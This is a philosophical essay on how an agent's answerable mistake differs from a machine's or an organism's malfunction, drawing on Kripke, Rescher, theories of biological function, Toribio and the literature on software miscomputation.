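# Answerability and Error: How an Agent's Mistake Differs from a Machine's Malfunction

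## What counts as an error, and what it is to answer for one

In the broadest sense, an error is any failure to meet a standard of correctness. People, instruments, bodily organs and computer programs all make errors in this sense, but we ask only people for their reasons. Philosophers of action, mind and biology disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think it determines little more than whom we may blame, while others think it determines whether errors exist at all.

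Suppose a pocket calculator, a pupil and a bookkeeper each add 68 and 57 and get 115. The correct answer is 125, so all three are wrong by the same amount, but we respond to them differently. We repair the calculator or throw it away, teach the pupil, and ask the bookkeeper for an explanation.

### Events and standards

The 115 on a display is a pattern of lit segments, and it is an error only relative to something that determines what the display should have shown.

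The sum comes from Saul Kripke, who used it in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that 125 is correct both as the arithmetical sum and as the answer that fits what the speaker means by the plus sign. Kripke imagined a sceptic who claims that the speaker's plus sign has always stood for a different function, one that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. By that function the right answer to 68 + 57 would be 5, and 125 would be as wrong as 115. Someone who merely forgets to carry the one still means addition by the plus sign, so 115 is a wrong answer to the sum rather than a right answer to some other question.

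Rules are one source of standards, and functions are another. A calculator that adds wrongly fails at what it is for, as does a heart that stops pumping. Where functions come from is disputed. According to *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, John Searle held that observers assign all functions, including those of organs. Purposes also set standards. The bookkeeper means to keep accurate books, and her client wants to know how much money is due. Truth is another standard. If the ledger records that a customer owes 115 but the customer owes 125, the entry is false, whatever anyone wanted from it. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes the philosopher John Haugeland's attempt to distinguish such standards. Haugeland argued that neither biological nor social rules can explain what it is to tell the truth.

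One event can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the bookkeeper guesses and happens to write 125. The entry is true and the client is content, but she went about it badly. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *The Ways of Error* (2009), calls this a procedural error, as opposed to the substantive error of reaching a wrong result, and he thinks that luck does not undo it. He also describes someone who is supposed to throw the left-hand switch at a green light and the right-hand switch at a red one, but who confuses both the colours and the sides. The two errors cancel out, so this person throws the correct switch every time.

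Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, distinguishes constitutive standards, which behaviour must meet to be an action at all, from standards of success, which an action must meet to succeed. If a sneeze jerks the bookkeeper's pen, the movement fails the constitutive standard, so the blot is not her mistake. When she adds the column incorrectly, she acts, more or less sensibly, but the action fails the standard of success. A person can therefore reject the charge of having made a mistake either by disputing that the action fell below any reasonable standard ("I did mean to do that") or by disputing that it was an exercise of their agency ("It was an accident").

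The bookkeeper could have arrived at 115 in quite different ways. She may have misread 57 as 47 and then added correctly, in which case the fault lies in a belief. Or she may have read both numbers correctly, known how to add, and dropped the carried digit. Amaya calls failures of the second kind performance mistakes and thinks philosophers have neglected them. His example is a person who intends to have a milkshake at lunch and, while still intending to, walks out of habit to the usual salad bar.

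A pupil may also arrive at 115 by correctly following a wrong procedure. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, examined schoolchildren's written arithmetic and concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. Whenever a column produced a carry, one boy wrote down the carried digit and dropped the units. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his answers were random. Given a word problem that came to 2975 + 1828, he set it up correctly and answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. The boy was applying his rule faithfully, so he needed to be taught the right one, and a reminder to be careful would not have helped him.

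### Rescher on error and malfunction

Rescher would say that the calculator malfunctioned rather than erred. He sorts errors into cognitive ones (false beliefs), practical ones (actions that defeat their aims) and evaluative ones (misjudgements of worth), all of which fall short of purposes that we have or should have. An error in his sense is something that somebody makes. We say that John made an error, not that an error happened to him. Aristotle had similarly distinguished a mistake, which always results from human agency, from a misfortune. Machines and instruments therefore malfunction, by which Rescher means that they fail to work as their deviser intended. Living things that cannot act voluntarily also commit no errors, except figuratively, even when they act against their own interests or destroy themselves.

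This is partly a choice about how to use the word "error". Rescher uses it for what others would call a mistake, which an agent makes and can be asked to answer for. He can accept that the calculator's 115 falls short of a standard, since his own definition of malfunction mentions one, the deviser's intention. But he also makes a substantive claim, that the failures of voluntary agents differ in kind from all others. Some philosophers of biology draw the line elsewhere. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, hold that organisms in general make mistakes, and that these are not just a kind of malfunction.

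In Rescher's example, a car runs out of fuel either because the driver forgot to fill the tank or because the tank leaked. The result is the same, and Rescher says the crucial difference lies only in how to prevent a repetition, because we instruct the human and inspect the machine. That separates the pupil from the calculator, but it does not separate the pupil from the bookkeeper, who knows how to carry and needs no lesson. When her client asks what happened, he wants her to account for the figure, though he may not be thinking about prevention. Perhaps he also wants to find out whether he can rely on the rest of the page.

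### Attributability, answerability, accountability

The literature on moral responsibility has three terms for what sets the bookkeeper apart.

An act is attributable to someone when it belongs to them in a way that shows something about them. If the bookkeeper rushes through small accounts because small clients bore her, her 115 shows how little she cares about them. The same entry would show nothing about her if somebody had jogged her elbow. Gary Watson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises, held that attributable behaviour can disclose an agent's basic evaluative outlook. Causing an outcome is not enough to make it attributable. A person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion, but may bear no moral responsibility for it. A faulty calculator can likewise cause a false entry in the ledger without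 being morally responsible for it.

A person is answerable for something when she is open, in principle, to demands that she justify it (Smith 2012, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*). Smith contrasts such demands with the question "Why are you so short?", which can at most be a request for a cause, because nobody can sensibly ask people to justify their height. Asking "Why does it say 115?" about the calculator is also a request for a cause, and a worn contact under a key may be a complete answer. Someone who puts nearly the same question to the bookkeeper is asking for her reasons.

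The phrase "in principle" covers cases where nobody present is entitled to ask for an explanation. A stranger who glances at the ledger has no such claim, but the entry is still the kind of thing the bookkeeper could have to justify. She also need not have reflected on her reasons at the time. For Smith, it is enough that she had reasons and can reasonably be expected to defend them. A dropped digit is hard to fit to this condition, since people do not drop digits for a reason. The bookkeeper can instead defend, or fail to defend, her conduct around the slip, such as entering the total without checking it. Philosophers dispute how much answerability requires in such cases.

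Answerability also involves someone to whom the agent must answer. Watson wrote, in a line quoted in *Holding others responsible*, that an individual is "responsible to others for something"; the bookkeeper answers to her client for the state of his accounts. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* concludes that the person who asks for an answer must be ready to listen to it, and must consider what the other person is capable of now as well as when she acted. Suppose that a stroke has since taken the bookkeeper's memory of the whole year. Demanding her reasons today would be misplaced, even though she was fully competent when she wrote 115.

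A person is accountable, not just answerable, when others may blame or sanction her if her answer fails. The client may rebuke the bookkeeper, withhold part of her fee or take his books elsewhere. Having to explain herself does not by itself make her liable to any of this. If she read 57 as 47 because the customer's handwriting was atrocious, her error is what Rescher calls inadvertent rather than culpable, and her explanation may reasonably end the matter. Sanctions also raise questions of fairness that do not arise when we only ask what an act shows about someone, and Watson gave this as a reason for treating accountability separately.

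In an earlier article, also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker treats the three as distinct kinds of responsibility. In one of his examples, Martha hints every year at the sort of anniversary gift she would like, but her husband George misses the hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, and she is privately disappointed. In a paired case, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker describes George as answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith replies that George is answerable in both, for failings of very different seriousness, and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Whoever is right, the client must still decide separately whether he can learn anything about his bookkeeper from the 115, whether to ask her for reasons, and whether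 to penalise her if the reasons are poor.

### What "normative weight" can mean

It is generally agreed that errors matter in some way, or "carry normative weight," a phrase that has three senses.

In the evaluative sense, an error has weight if we rightly judge the thing defective because of it. The calculator's 115 has this weight because it shows that the calculator is a bad one, or at least is working badly. Such judgements come in degrees, and Rescher distinguishes two scales. The extent of an error is how far off it is, and its gravity is how serious its consequences are. If John is in Brussels, placing him in Paris is a smaller error in extent than placing him in Pago Pago, but the two are equally grave if the point was to establish that he was at the scene of a crime. Likewise, a shortfall of ten may be trivial in an exercise book but serious in a ledger.

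An error can also matter because it is bad for the system that makes it. A calculator has no welfare, so when it adds wrongly, the only harm is to whoever relied on the figure. An animal that eats something poisonous is harmed itself. Rescher's involuntary beings act against their own interests without committing errors in his sense, and their failures matter in this way and no other that he recognises. Amaya notes that we typically evaluate the actions of minimal agents by survival, reproductive success and the like, which are roughly standards of this sort.

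The remaining sense concerns what the system must now do. The bookkeeper who wrote 115 owes her client a reason, a corrected entry, and perhaps amends if he sent out a bill for ten too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna's theory of moral responsibility treats this as a stage in an exchange in which someone acts, another person responds with blame, and the first then accounts for the act, for example by apologising. An agent can have this obligation even when the error has not harmed her, so the bookkeeper still has to put the false entry right if she loses nothing by it.

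The pupil is harder to classify. A teacher who asks how he got 115 is partly asking for his reasons and partly looking for the faulty step. If the pupil owes anything, it may only be another attempt at the sum.

### Three theses

Three claims about answerability and error need separating, since someone can accept a weaker one and reject a stronger.

The weakest thesis is that only systems that can answer for what they do can properly be blamed for their errors. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace held a similar view. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if they are at least a candidate for exchanging criticism and justification. The blame thesis doesn't make the calculator's 115 any less wrong, and it allows that the poisoned animal's failure is bad for the animal.

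According to the next thesis, only a system that can answer owes reasons, correction or amends for its errors. Such obligations extend beyond blame, because a person can owe a correction for an error that nobody would hold against her, as the bookkeeper does after misreading bad handwriting. The thesis does not apply to the other two senses of normative weight.

The strongest thesis is that without answerable beings there would be no errors of any kind, only deviations from what usually happens, with nothing to make them wrong. On this view, a heart that stopped in a world without people would differ from hearts that beat, but it would not have malfunctioned. Two of the positions above are similar to this thesis but not identical to it. Searle's claim that observers assign all functions would remove malfunction from a world without observers. Rescher writes that if there were no thinkers,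 real things would still exist but misconceptions about them would not. His claim is about thinkers and misconceptions, and it doesn't directly apply to hearts.

The strongest thesis, the one about existence, also differs from the other two in scope. It requires only that there be answerable beings somewhere, whereas the theses about blame and debt concern whether the system that errs can itself answer for the error. The strongest thesis therefore allows the calculator's 115 to be a real error, provided that the standard it fails to meet depends on people who can answer for their own errors.

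## Malfunction, misrepresentation and mistake

A heart that stops in a world without people has malfunctioned only if something other than people makes pumping its function. Hearts also make a thumping noise and add to the body's weight, but nobody thinks a heart has failed because it beats quietly. Philosophers who look for the standard in nature therefore have to explain what singles out pumping. They also have to explain why the standard still applies to a heart that can no longer pump, since that heart is failing only if pumping is still its function.

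### What earlier hearts did

In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) quote this definition in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* and point out that it contains a loop, since an effect of X must help explain why X is there. Pumping blood helps explain why hearts exist, but the noise they make does not, so the definition counts only the pumping as a function. But a heart that has never pumped is not there because it pumps, so, read literally, the definition implies that pumping is not its function and that it cannot malfunction by failing to pump.

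Ruth Millikan and others removed this difficulty with an etiological account, which defines a part's function by its causal history. The function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and have offspring that inherited similar hearts. Under Millikan's 1989 definition, which Toribio quotes, a thing can also have a function because it was produced by a device that has that function and normally performs it by producing such things. A bird's alarm at one particular butterfly has no ancestors, but the mechanism that produced it does, and those earlier mechanisms kept birds alive by producing alarms.

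On this view, a heart malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing. But many things fail to do what they are for without malfunctioning. Most sperm cells, for example, never fertilise an egg, though nothing need be wrong with them. Millikan came to think that nearly all failures result from surrounding conditions in this way, and that malfunction in the strict sense is rare.

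Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that the etiological account leaves no room for malfunction. The peppered moths around Manchester illustrate his argument. While lichen covered the tree trunks, pale wings hid the moths from birds. After industrial soot killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, dark wings hid them instead. Wing colouring in general is one type of trait, and dark wings are a narrower type. If wing colouring in general has the function of hiding moths on sooty trunks, then pale wings have that function too, although they never hid moths there. If only dark wings have the function, then a wing must have the property that selection favoured to belong to the type, and a wing without it does not belong. Likewise, a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type whose members are supposed to pump, so it is not malfunctioning.

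Ema Sullivan-Bissett first replies that Davies has shown, at most, that a heart must start out able to pump to belong to the type, and that he gives no reason why it must stay able to. A heart that beat for sixty years and then stopped still belongs to the type, so it malfunctions.

Hearts that were defective from the beginning need a different answer, and for them she proposes a type that is wider than one of Davies's and narrower than the other. An organ belongs to this type if it descends from an organ that pumped and was selected for pumping, and if it shares with that ancestor one of a range of structures, some of which pump badly or not at all. She suggests that gene expression could define the range, so that an organ belongs if the process that built it was close enough to the one that built working hearts. In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene, TBX5, commonly leave a defect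 in the wall between the two sides of the heart. She counts the result as a "reasonable attempt" at a heart, and therefore as a malfunctioning heart, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not be a heart.

The reply shows that someone who already believes in functional norms can describe a defective heart without contradicting herself. It does not show that such norms exist, and Sullivan-Bissett does not claim that it does. Davies, who wants to remove norms from nature altogether, could accept every fact about TBX5 and ancestral hearts and still deny that a heart is supposed to do anything. The word "reasonable" is also a metaphor, since natural selection does not attempt anything. How far an organ can differ from ancestral hearts before it stops being a heart also remains vague.

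### What a heart does for its own body

Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, object to the etiological account on other grounds. Millikan accepts that an accidental, molecule-for-molecule double of a thing with functions would have no functions, because it would lack the original's history. Yet an animal's double would have a heart that kept it alive just as well as the original's, so having a function would make no causal difference to the animal. They also object that the account treats total heart failure and mild shortsightedness alike, as departures from what selection favoured, although heart failure kills and a shortsighted monkey may survive by relying on its hearing and its companions.

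Organisational accounts look for the standard in how living things keep themselves going. A cell, unlike a rock, has to work constantly to stay in one piece. In an animal, the heart moves the blood, which carries nutrients and waste. The cells depend on this transport, and their activity keeps the heart beating. For Christensen and Bickhard, a dysfunction is "a process requirement not met", and its seriousness depends on how many other processes needed the missing contribution.

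Mossio and colleagues turn a similar idea into a definition. A part of a system has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but it does not meet the last condition, so nothing in it has a function. Oxygen is useful to an animal because it helps maintain the animal, but it has no function there because the animal does not produce it. A part is dysfunctional if the body still produces and maintains it but it no longer helps maintain the body.

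Read strictly, the definition implies that a stopped heart has no function, because a part must contribute in order to have one. Davies drew the same consequence from the rival etiological account. Mossio and colleagues avoid it by judging the heart against the ways in which organisms of its class maintain themselves. Class membership then plays much of the role that ancestry plays in the etiological account.

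Organisms that are ailing but alive pose a related difficulty. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, points out that if the only standard is whether the organism stays alive, all its parts are functioning until it dies. He discusses an account by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio that tries to allow for failures short of death, and which requires a regulating mechanism. On their account, when the nervous system puts the body under stress in an emergency and the heart pumps more blood, a coronary artery malfunctions if it does not widen enough to carry that blood. Barandiaran objects that an artery can also narrow harmfully in someone at rest, and that the regulating mechanism can itself fail.

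His alternative measures failure against a rate of change. In his simplest model, a cell needs food to keep up its stock of metabolites, the chemicals its life depends on, and it dies when the stock reaches zero. For some combinations of stock and food supply, the cell can survive indefinitely. For others, it will starve unless the supply rises, and for the rest, no increase can save it. When the cell is in danger but can still recover, there is a slowest steady increase in food that would avert death, and the cell's feeding mechanism ought to achieve it. A mechanism that raises the intake too slowly is subfunctional, one that lowers it or changes it at random is malfunctional, and one that does nothing when it needs to act is nonfunctional.

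A failing part can also be hard to detect because another part compensates for it. When one kidney fails, the other can take over its share of the filtering for a time and keep the blood clean. Barandiaran still counts the damaged kidney as dysfunctional, because the extra work eventually scars the healthy one and the rest of the body is organized around having two kidneys.

An organ that selection favoured for something it no longer does keeps that function on the etiological account but loses it on the organisational account. A useful new organ with no history of selection has a function only on the organisational account. On both accounts, a stopped heart has failed at what it was for, whether or not anyone is there to notice. If either account is right, the thesis that there would be no errors without answerable beings is false of hearts. Neither account settles whether such a failure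 matters to an organism that cannot answer for anything.

### The shopper and the detective

A false ledger entry gets something wrong about the world, while a stopped heart does not. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in her 1957 book *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up identical. Suppose the man takes coffee but the detective writes "tea". The detective can correct the error by changing the word. If the shopper's own list says "tea" and he takes coffee, changing the word corrects nothing, and he has to go back to the shelf. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

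The detective's record is wrong, whereas the shopper's error is in the performance. If the shopper still meant to buy tea, he made a performance mistake, like the person who walked to the salad bar. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, calls such errors slips. Occasionally the fault is in the shopper's list, as in Toribio's example of a list of things that are practically impossible to find.

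The bookkeeper's 115 is an error of both sorts. It misstates what the customer owes, which she can correct by changing the figure. She also added wrongly, and changing the figure later does not make that adding correct. When a heart stops, we try to restart it and do not cross out the sentence "hearts pump blood". In this respect a heart is more like the shopper than the detective, but it has no list and no intention to follow one.

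### Haugeland's bird

Some parts of animals represent the world, or seem to. Eyes and alarm mechanisms, for example, can misrepresent things, sometimes because they are damaged. John Haugeland argued in 1998 that if biology is the only source of standards, such parts can go wrong only by being damaged.

Haugeland imagined a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not. The birds have a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and triggers avoidance. One day a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Another accepts a rare orange one that is poisonous. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the first bird mistook its butterfly for a poisonous one, or that the second took its butterfly for a safe one. He thought that biology gives the response only one possible object, which is whatever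 triggers it in normal birds under normal conditions, in this case yellow butterflies. The harmless butterfly was yellow and the poisonous one was not, so both birds responded correctly. On this view, a bird could be wrong about a butterfly only if something in the bird were malfunctioning.

Theories on which a thought means whatever causes it face a similar difficulty, called the disjunction problem. If a horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow", then horses in the dark are among the causes of that thought. Such a theory cannot distinguish a false thought about a cow from a true thought about a cow-or-horse-in-the-dark. Kripke's sceptic similarly reinterpreted 5 as the right answer to a different sum.

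Millikan's theory deals with both cases by defining what a signal represents in terms of what the animal uses it for. Avoiding a yellow butterfly helped ancestral birds only when the butterfly was poisonous. The signal therefore represents poison, and it is false when the butterfly is harmless, even though every part of the bird is working properly.

Whether this answers Haugeland depends on how we describe what selection favoured. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, imagines mice whose hearing has evolved to be attuned to a band of frequencies in which the local hawks are noisy. A mutation makes some hawks almost silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one approaching. Winning argues that the mouse's hearing has malfunctioned if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, but not if selection favoured it for detecting noisy hawks or sounds in general. He thinks the history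 of selection does not settle which description is right. "Malfunction" seems the wrong word even in the first case, because hearing in perfect order can fail at its task when conditions change, much as a healthy sperm cell can fail to reach an egg. But the choice of description is still a difficulty, because Haugeland needs the mechanism to have been selected for avoiding yellow butterflies, and Millikan needs it to have been selected for avoiding poisonous ones. In Millikan's favour, the mechanism would hardly have spread if yellow had been unrelated to poison.

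### Toribio's three categories

Toribio thinks Haugeland was wrong about the bird but right that biological theories leave something out. In her view, the bird gets something wrong even though nothing in it is broken. It behaves as if the environment were the same as usual, but this time it is different. The bird may starve if it refuses a harmless butterfly, or die if it eats a poisonous one.

Toribio compares this with a fall down the steps outside her house. There are twelve steps, but an optical illusion makes her see ten. Her eyes and brain are working as they should, yet they misrepresent the number of steps. A fall caused by arthritis would have involved a malfunction but no misrepresentation, since she would have seen all twelve. She calls cases like the illusion and the bird "mindless misrepresentation", in which a creature misrepresents the world but is not at fault.

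Her remaining category is "cognitive error", and her example is a trained logician called Joe. He knows that London is larger than Paris, and he has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. It follows from what he believes that London is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London.

Toribio argues that Joe's assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with these cities, so its falsity does not consist in failing at a task, such as allowing the right amount of time to cross St. Louis. Toribio also considers Joe answerable for the assertion, since someone could properly ask for his reasons, and they would reveal a fault that Joe himself could see. We can say of Joe, but not of the bird, that he should have done better.

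The first point draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. Saying "I'm sorry" after a quarrel may bring about a reconciliation, but so might a loud explosion in the neighbourhood, by alarming the other person into forgetting the quarrel. The explosion would be right only because it worked, whereas the apology works because of what the words mean. Toribio concludes that theories like Millikan's explain the kind of rightness that amounts to success at a task, so they can account for the bird but not for Joe. She calls accounting for Joe the "hard problem" of normativity.

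Toribio finds a parallel in Anglo-American criminal law, which convicts people only if they committed a criminal act with a guilty mind. Mrs Griffiths, who was 85 and had senile dementia, suffocated her sleeping granddaughter because she mistook the baby for a wild animal. The law did not hold her responsible, and Toribio compares the wrongness of her act to that of a malfunctioning system. Ngok Keir, in Sudan, heard noises outside his house and threw his fish spear at what he thought was a monkey, killing a woman who was cutting sorghum. Monkeys often raided the crop there and it was legal to spear them, so the court found him not guilty. Nothing was wrong with Keir's mind, and Toribio groups his case with the bird's. Sane people who are guilty of their crimes correspond to Joe.

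### Whether Joe's error is a new kind of error

Mrs Griffiths belongs in two of the categories. Toribio acknowledges in a footnote that a malfunction in her brain caused her to misrepresent the child, so hers is also a case of mindless misrepresentation. The categories are therefore not successive grades of error, because whether a part has failed, whether someone is wrong about the world and whether she is to blame are three separate questions.

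Keir, unlike the bird, made a mistake he could answer for. He inferred that there was a monkey from the noises and from what he knew about that field, and the court acquitted him because the inference was reasonable. If someone asks him why he threw the spear, he has a good answer. Because Toribio moves freely between "answerable", "responsible" and "culpable", her middle category contains both animals that nobody could ask for reasons and people whose reasons were good enough. The person on the steps also made a mistake she could answer for. She can say that she saw only ten, though somebody might still ask why she did not know how many steps there were outside her own house.

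Joe's case combines two features that can occur separately. Suppose he had no beliefs about Paris and had read in a reputable atlas, because of a misprint, that St. Louis is larger than London. When he repeats this, his statement is false in the same way as before, but we could not reasonably say that he should have done better. Toribio counts a misrepresentation as mindless if we should not hold the agent accountable for the error it causes, so on this test the misled Joe belongs with the bird. By Taylor's test he belongs with the original Joe, because the falsity of his statement still does not consist in failure at a task. The two tests give different results, so they cannot both define the category.

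For the false statement, then, "should have done better" describes a new relation to the same error. The sizes of the cities make the statement false. What we can ask of Joe depends on his training, his other beliefs and the evidence he had, and all of these could change without making the statement any more or less false. Criminal lawyers often separate the act from the guilty mind in the same way, since Keir and a murderer might throw the same spear at the same woman. But only one of these killings is legally murder, which is some reason to think that the killer's state of mind makes it a different deed.

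The hard problem for theories like Millikan's therefore becomes explaining how a statement about cities the speaker will never visit can be false, both when Joe was misled and when he reasoned badly. Toribio suggests that explaining normativity in natural terms may go together with explaining responsibility. But statements could be false in this way even in a community where nobody blamed anyone for them.

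Her account of the simpler errors is also doubtful. She holds that malfunction and mindless misrepresentation break only what Haugeland called factual rules, which describe what happens, while cognitive errors break governing rules, which determine what ought to happen. Her example of a factual rule is the detective's list, which is at fault when it doesn't match the basket. By that reasoning, a stopped heart would show only that we had described hearts badly, whereas on both the etiological and the organisational account the heart itself has failed.

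It is also puzzling that a trained logician would believe both premises and assert the opposite of what follows from them. Perhaps he meant to say that London is larger than St. Louis and mixed up the names, which would be a slip in Felix's sense. His reasons would then be good reasons for the sentence he meant to say, and he would take back the one he said. We might still tell him that he should have been more careful, but we would have found no error in his reasoning.

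If Joe did reason badly, however, he made a second error, which the Joe with the misprinted atlas did not make. His assertion contradicts what he already believed, whatever the sizes of the cities. If his source had been wrong about Paris, and St. Louis really were larger than London, his assertion would have been true and his reasoning just as bad. This gives Toribio a better case for a new kind of error, because Joe has fallen short of a standard of consistency and can discover this without looking at a map. Haugeland's own account of truth-telling also depends on a speaker's commitment to standards. But three sentences on a sheet of paper can contradict one another in the same way, whoever or whatever wrote them. Joe differs from the sheet of paper because he believes the two premises and has asserted the third sentence himself, so once someone points out the contradiction, he has to give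 up one of the three.

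## Wrong outputs from computers and trained models

A computer can print contradictory sentences as easily as a person can write them. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed such false outputs when he replied to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the complaint confused two kinds of error.

Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers tend to ignore these errors and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no parts that could break. Abstract machines cannot have errors of functioning, and Turing granted that in this sense machines never make mistakes. Errors of conclusion arise only when someone attaches a meaning to a machine's output. A machine commits one when it types a false equation or a false English sentence, and Turing saw no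 reason to think this impossible. A machine could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. It could also generalise from observations as scientists do, and we should expect any such method to give false results occasionally.

*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design. Turing's category is wider. Suppose a generalising machine has recorded only white swans and types "All swans are white." The sentence is false, although every part works and the designers may have chosen the best method there is. On Millikan's account, Haugeland's bird was in the same position when it rejected the harmless yellow butterfly.

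Abstract machines can also be badly designed. Palmeiro (2021), in *What can Philosophy say, in principle, about Computers?*, recounts how Donald Davies found "quite bad programming errors" in Turing's own specification of his universal machine, the abstract forerunner of the modern computer. When Davies pointed them out, Turing was furious and insisted that the machine was right in principle. It could not break down, but as specified it would not have done what he intended.

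### Kripke's adding machine

To find an error of functioning, we compare what a machine does with what it is meant to do. Kripke argued in his 1982 book that examining the machine alone cannot show us what it is meant to do.

He imagined someone who tries to answer the sceptic by pointing to an adding machine and saying that the plus sign stands for whatever function this machine computes. If "this machine" means its program, the sceptic can reinterpret the program's symbols just as he reinterpreted the plus sign. If it means the physical object, there are two further difficulties. The first is that the object is finite, so it can handle only numbers up to a certain size. An eight-digit calculator behaves the same way whether its function is addition or one that agrees with addition for numbers of up to eight digits and gives 5 for anything larger.

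The other difficulty is that physical objects break down. Wires melt and gears slip, and the machine then gives answers that nobody would accept as sums. Kripke pointed out that we call this a malfunction because it departs from what the designer intended. If the designer had wanted the gear to slip at that point, the machine would be working as intended.

Suppose a teacher commissions a device that shows pupils what happens when they forget to carry. It should display 115 for 68 + 57. Its circuits could be identical to those of a faulty calculator, so only what designers or users want from each device makes 115 right on one and wrong on the other. Saying that the faulty calculator would show 125 in normal conditions still relies on its purpose, because we have to know what it is for before we can say which conditions are normal.

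Hearts differ from calculators if either account of biological function is right, because ancestry or the upkeep of the body then sets the standard without anyone's intentions. Calculators also have a kind of ancestry, since manufacturers copy models that add correctly, but they do so because customers want correct sums, so the standard still depends on what people want. The strongest thesis, that there would be no errors without answerable beings, is therefore more plausible for calculators than for hearts. Even for calculators, Kripke's argument shows only that someone must have intentions for the machine, not that this person must also be able to answer for them.

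### Faults of design and faults of hardware

Philosophers of computing use the term miscomputation for a computation that a machine performs wrongly. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists five kinds that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes. They differ in whether we judge the machine by its designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the factory built, its programming or its use. A calculator that shows 115 instead of 125 could illustrate any of them. The designer may have wanted an adding machine but drawn a circuit that drops the carry. The factory may have left out a connection that was in the blueprint. A component may have worn out in a calculator that was built correctly. On a programmable machine, the instructions may have omitted the carry. Or the user may have pressed 5 instead of 6, in which case the machine has correctly added 58 and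 57.

*Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) sorts errors by the stage at which they enter a system: specification, algorithm, code or running hardware. In Buda and colleagues' summary, "mistakes" are conceptual errors, as when an engineer misunderstands what the designer wanted. "Failures" are material errors, such as a badly worded requirement or an algorithm that carries out a requirement poorly. "Slips" are errors in the code itself, a narrower sense of the word than in Felix's work on action. Programming tools now usually catch them before the program runs. "Operational malfunctions" happen when hardware fails during use. People commit the first three kinds of error, and we could ask them for their reasons, but an operational malfunction may occur without anyone having done anything wrong.

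Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software that gives the wrong result on sound hardware has almost never, strictly speaking, malfunctioned. They first distinguish two ways an artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions when it does its job but has an avoidable bad side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

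A single copy of a program cannot dysfunction in this sense, because all copies contain the same instructions and are equally reliable unless their hardware differs. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies x by y but accidentally writes one that adds them. Nobody notices when the program is given 2 and 2, because it returns 4 as expected, but given 3 and 4 it returns 7 instead of 12. Every copy does the same and computes x + y perfectly. They conclude that such faults are "simply design errors for which only the designer can be deemed responsible".

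Floridi and colleagues treat side effects similarly. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file Windows needed to start up. After players installed the update, several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the fault, so there was no normal copy to compare a faulty one with. They allow only that a whole type of software can misfunction in comparison with another. A word processor that restarts whenever the user combines certain languages and indents a line misfunctions in this loose sense if a rival program does not do the same.

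The conclusion depends heavily on comparing a thing with others of its type. Floridi and colleagues accept that, by the same reasoning, a ballpoint pen does not dysfunction if its model never writes well. Unlike a program, an individual pen can also wear out or leave the factory defective. But a user who wanted 12 and got 7 has a wrong answer wherever we locate the fault, and she can discover this without comparing copies of the program.

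de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind the argument. One is that engineers have complete control over what a machine does through the software they write. In fact, programs have become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The other is that a piece of software is a self-contained unit. Running a program now involves many other people's products and activities, so its performance can deteriorate without a hardware failure or a design error. Buda and colleagues object that the responsibility then simply moves to other engineers, since on this analysis the fault in the EVE Online case partly lies with the people who wrote Windows and let the update interfere with the file. Which of these people should answer for such a fault is a further question. The objection does show that tracing a wrong output to someone's design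 is easier when one person designed everything.

### The AND gate that became an OR gate

Dewhurst goes further than Floridi and colleagues and argues that miscomputation never occurs, even when hardware fails. He starts from Piccinini's view that a physical computer is a mechanism that transforms digits according to a rule. The digits are physical states, such as voltage levels, that the machine's parts respond to differently. According to Dewhurst, a part's physical structure determines the rule it follows.

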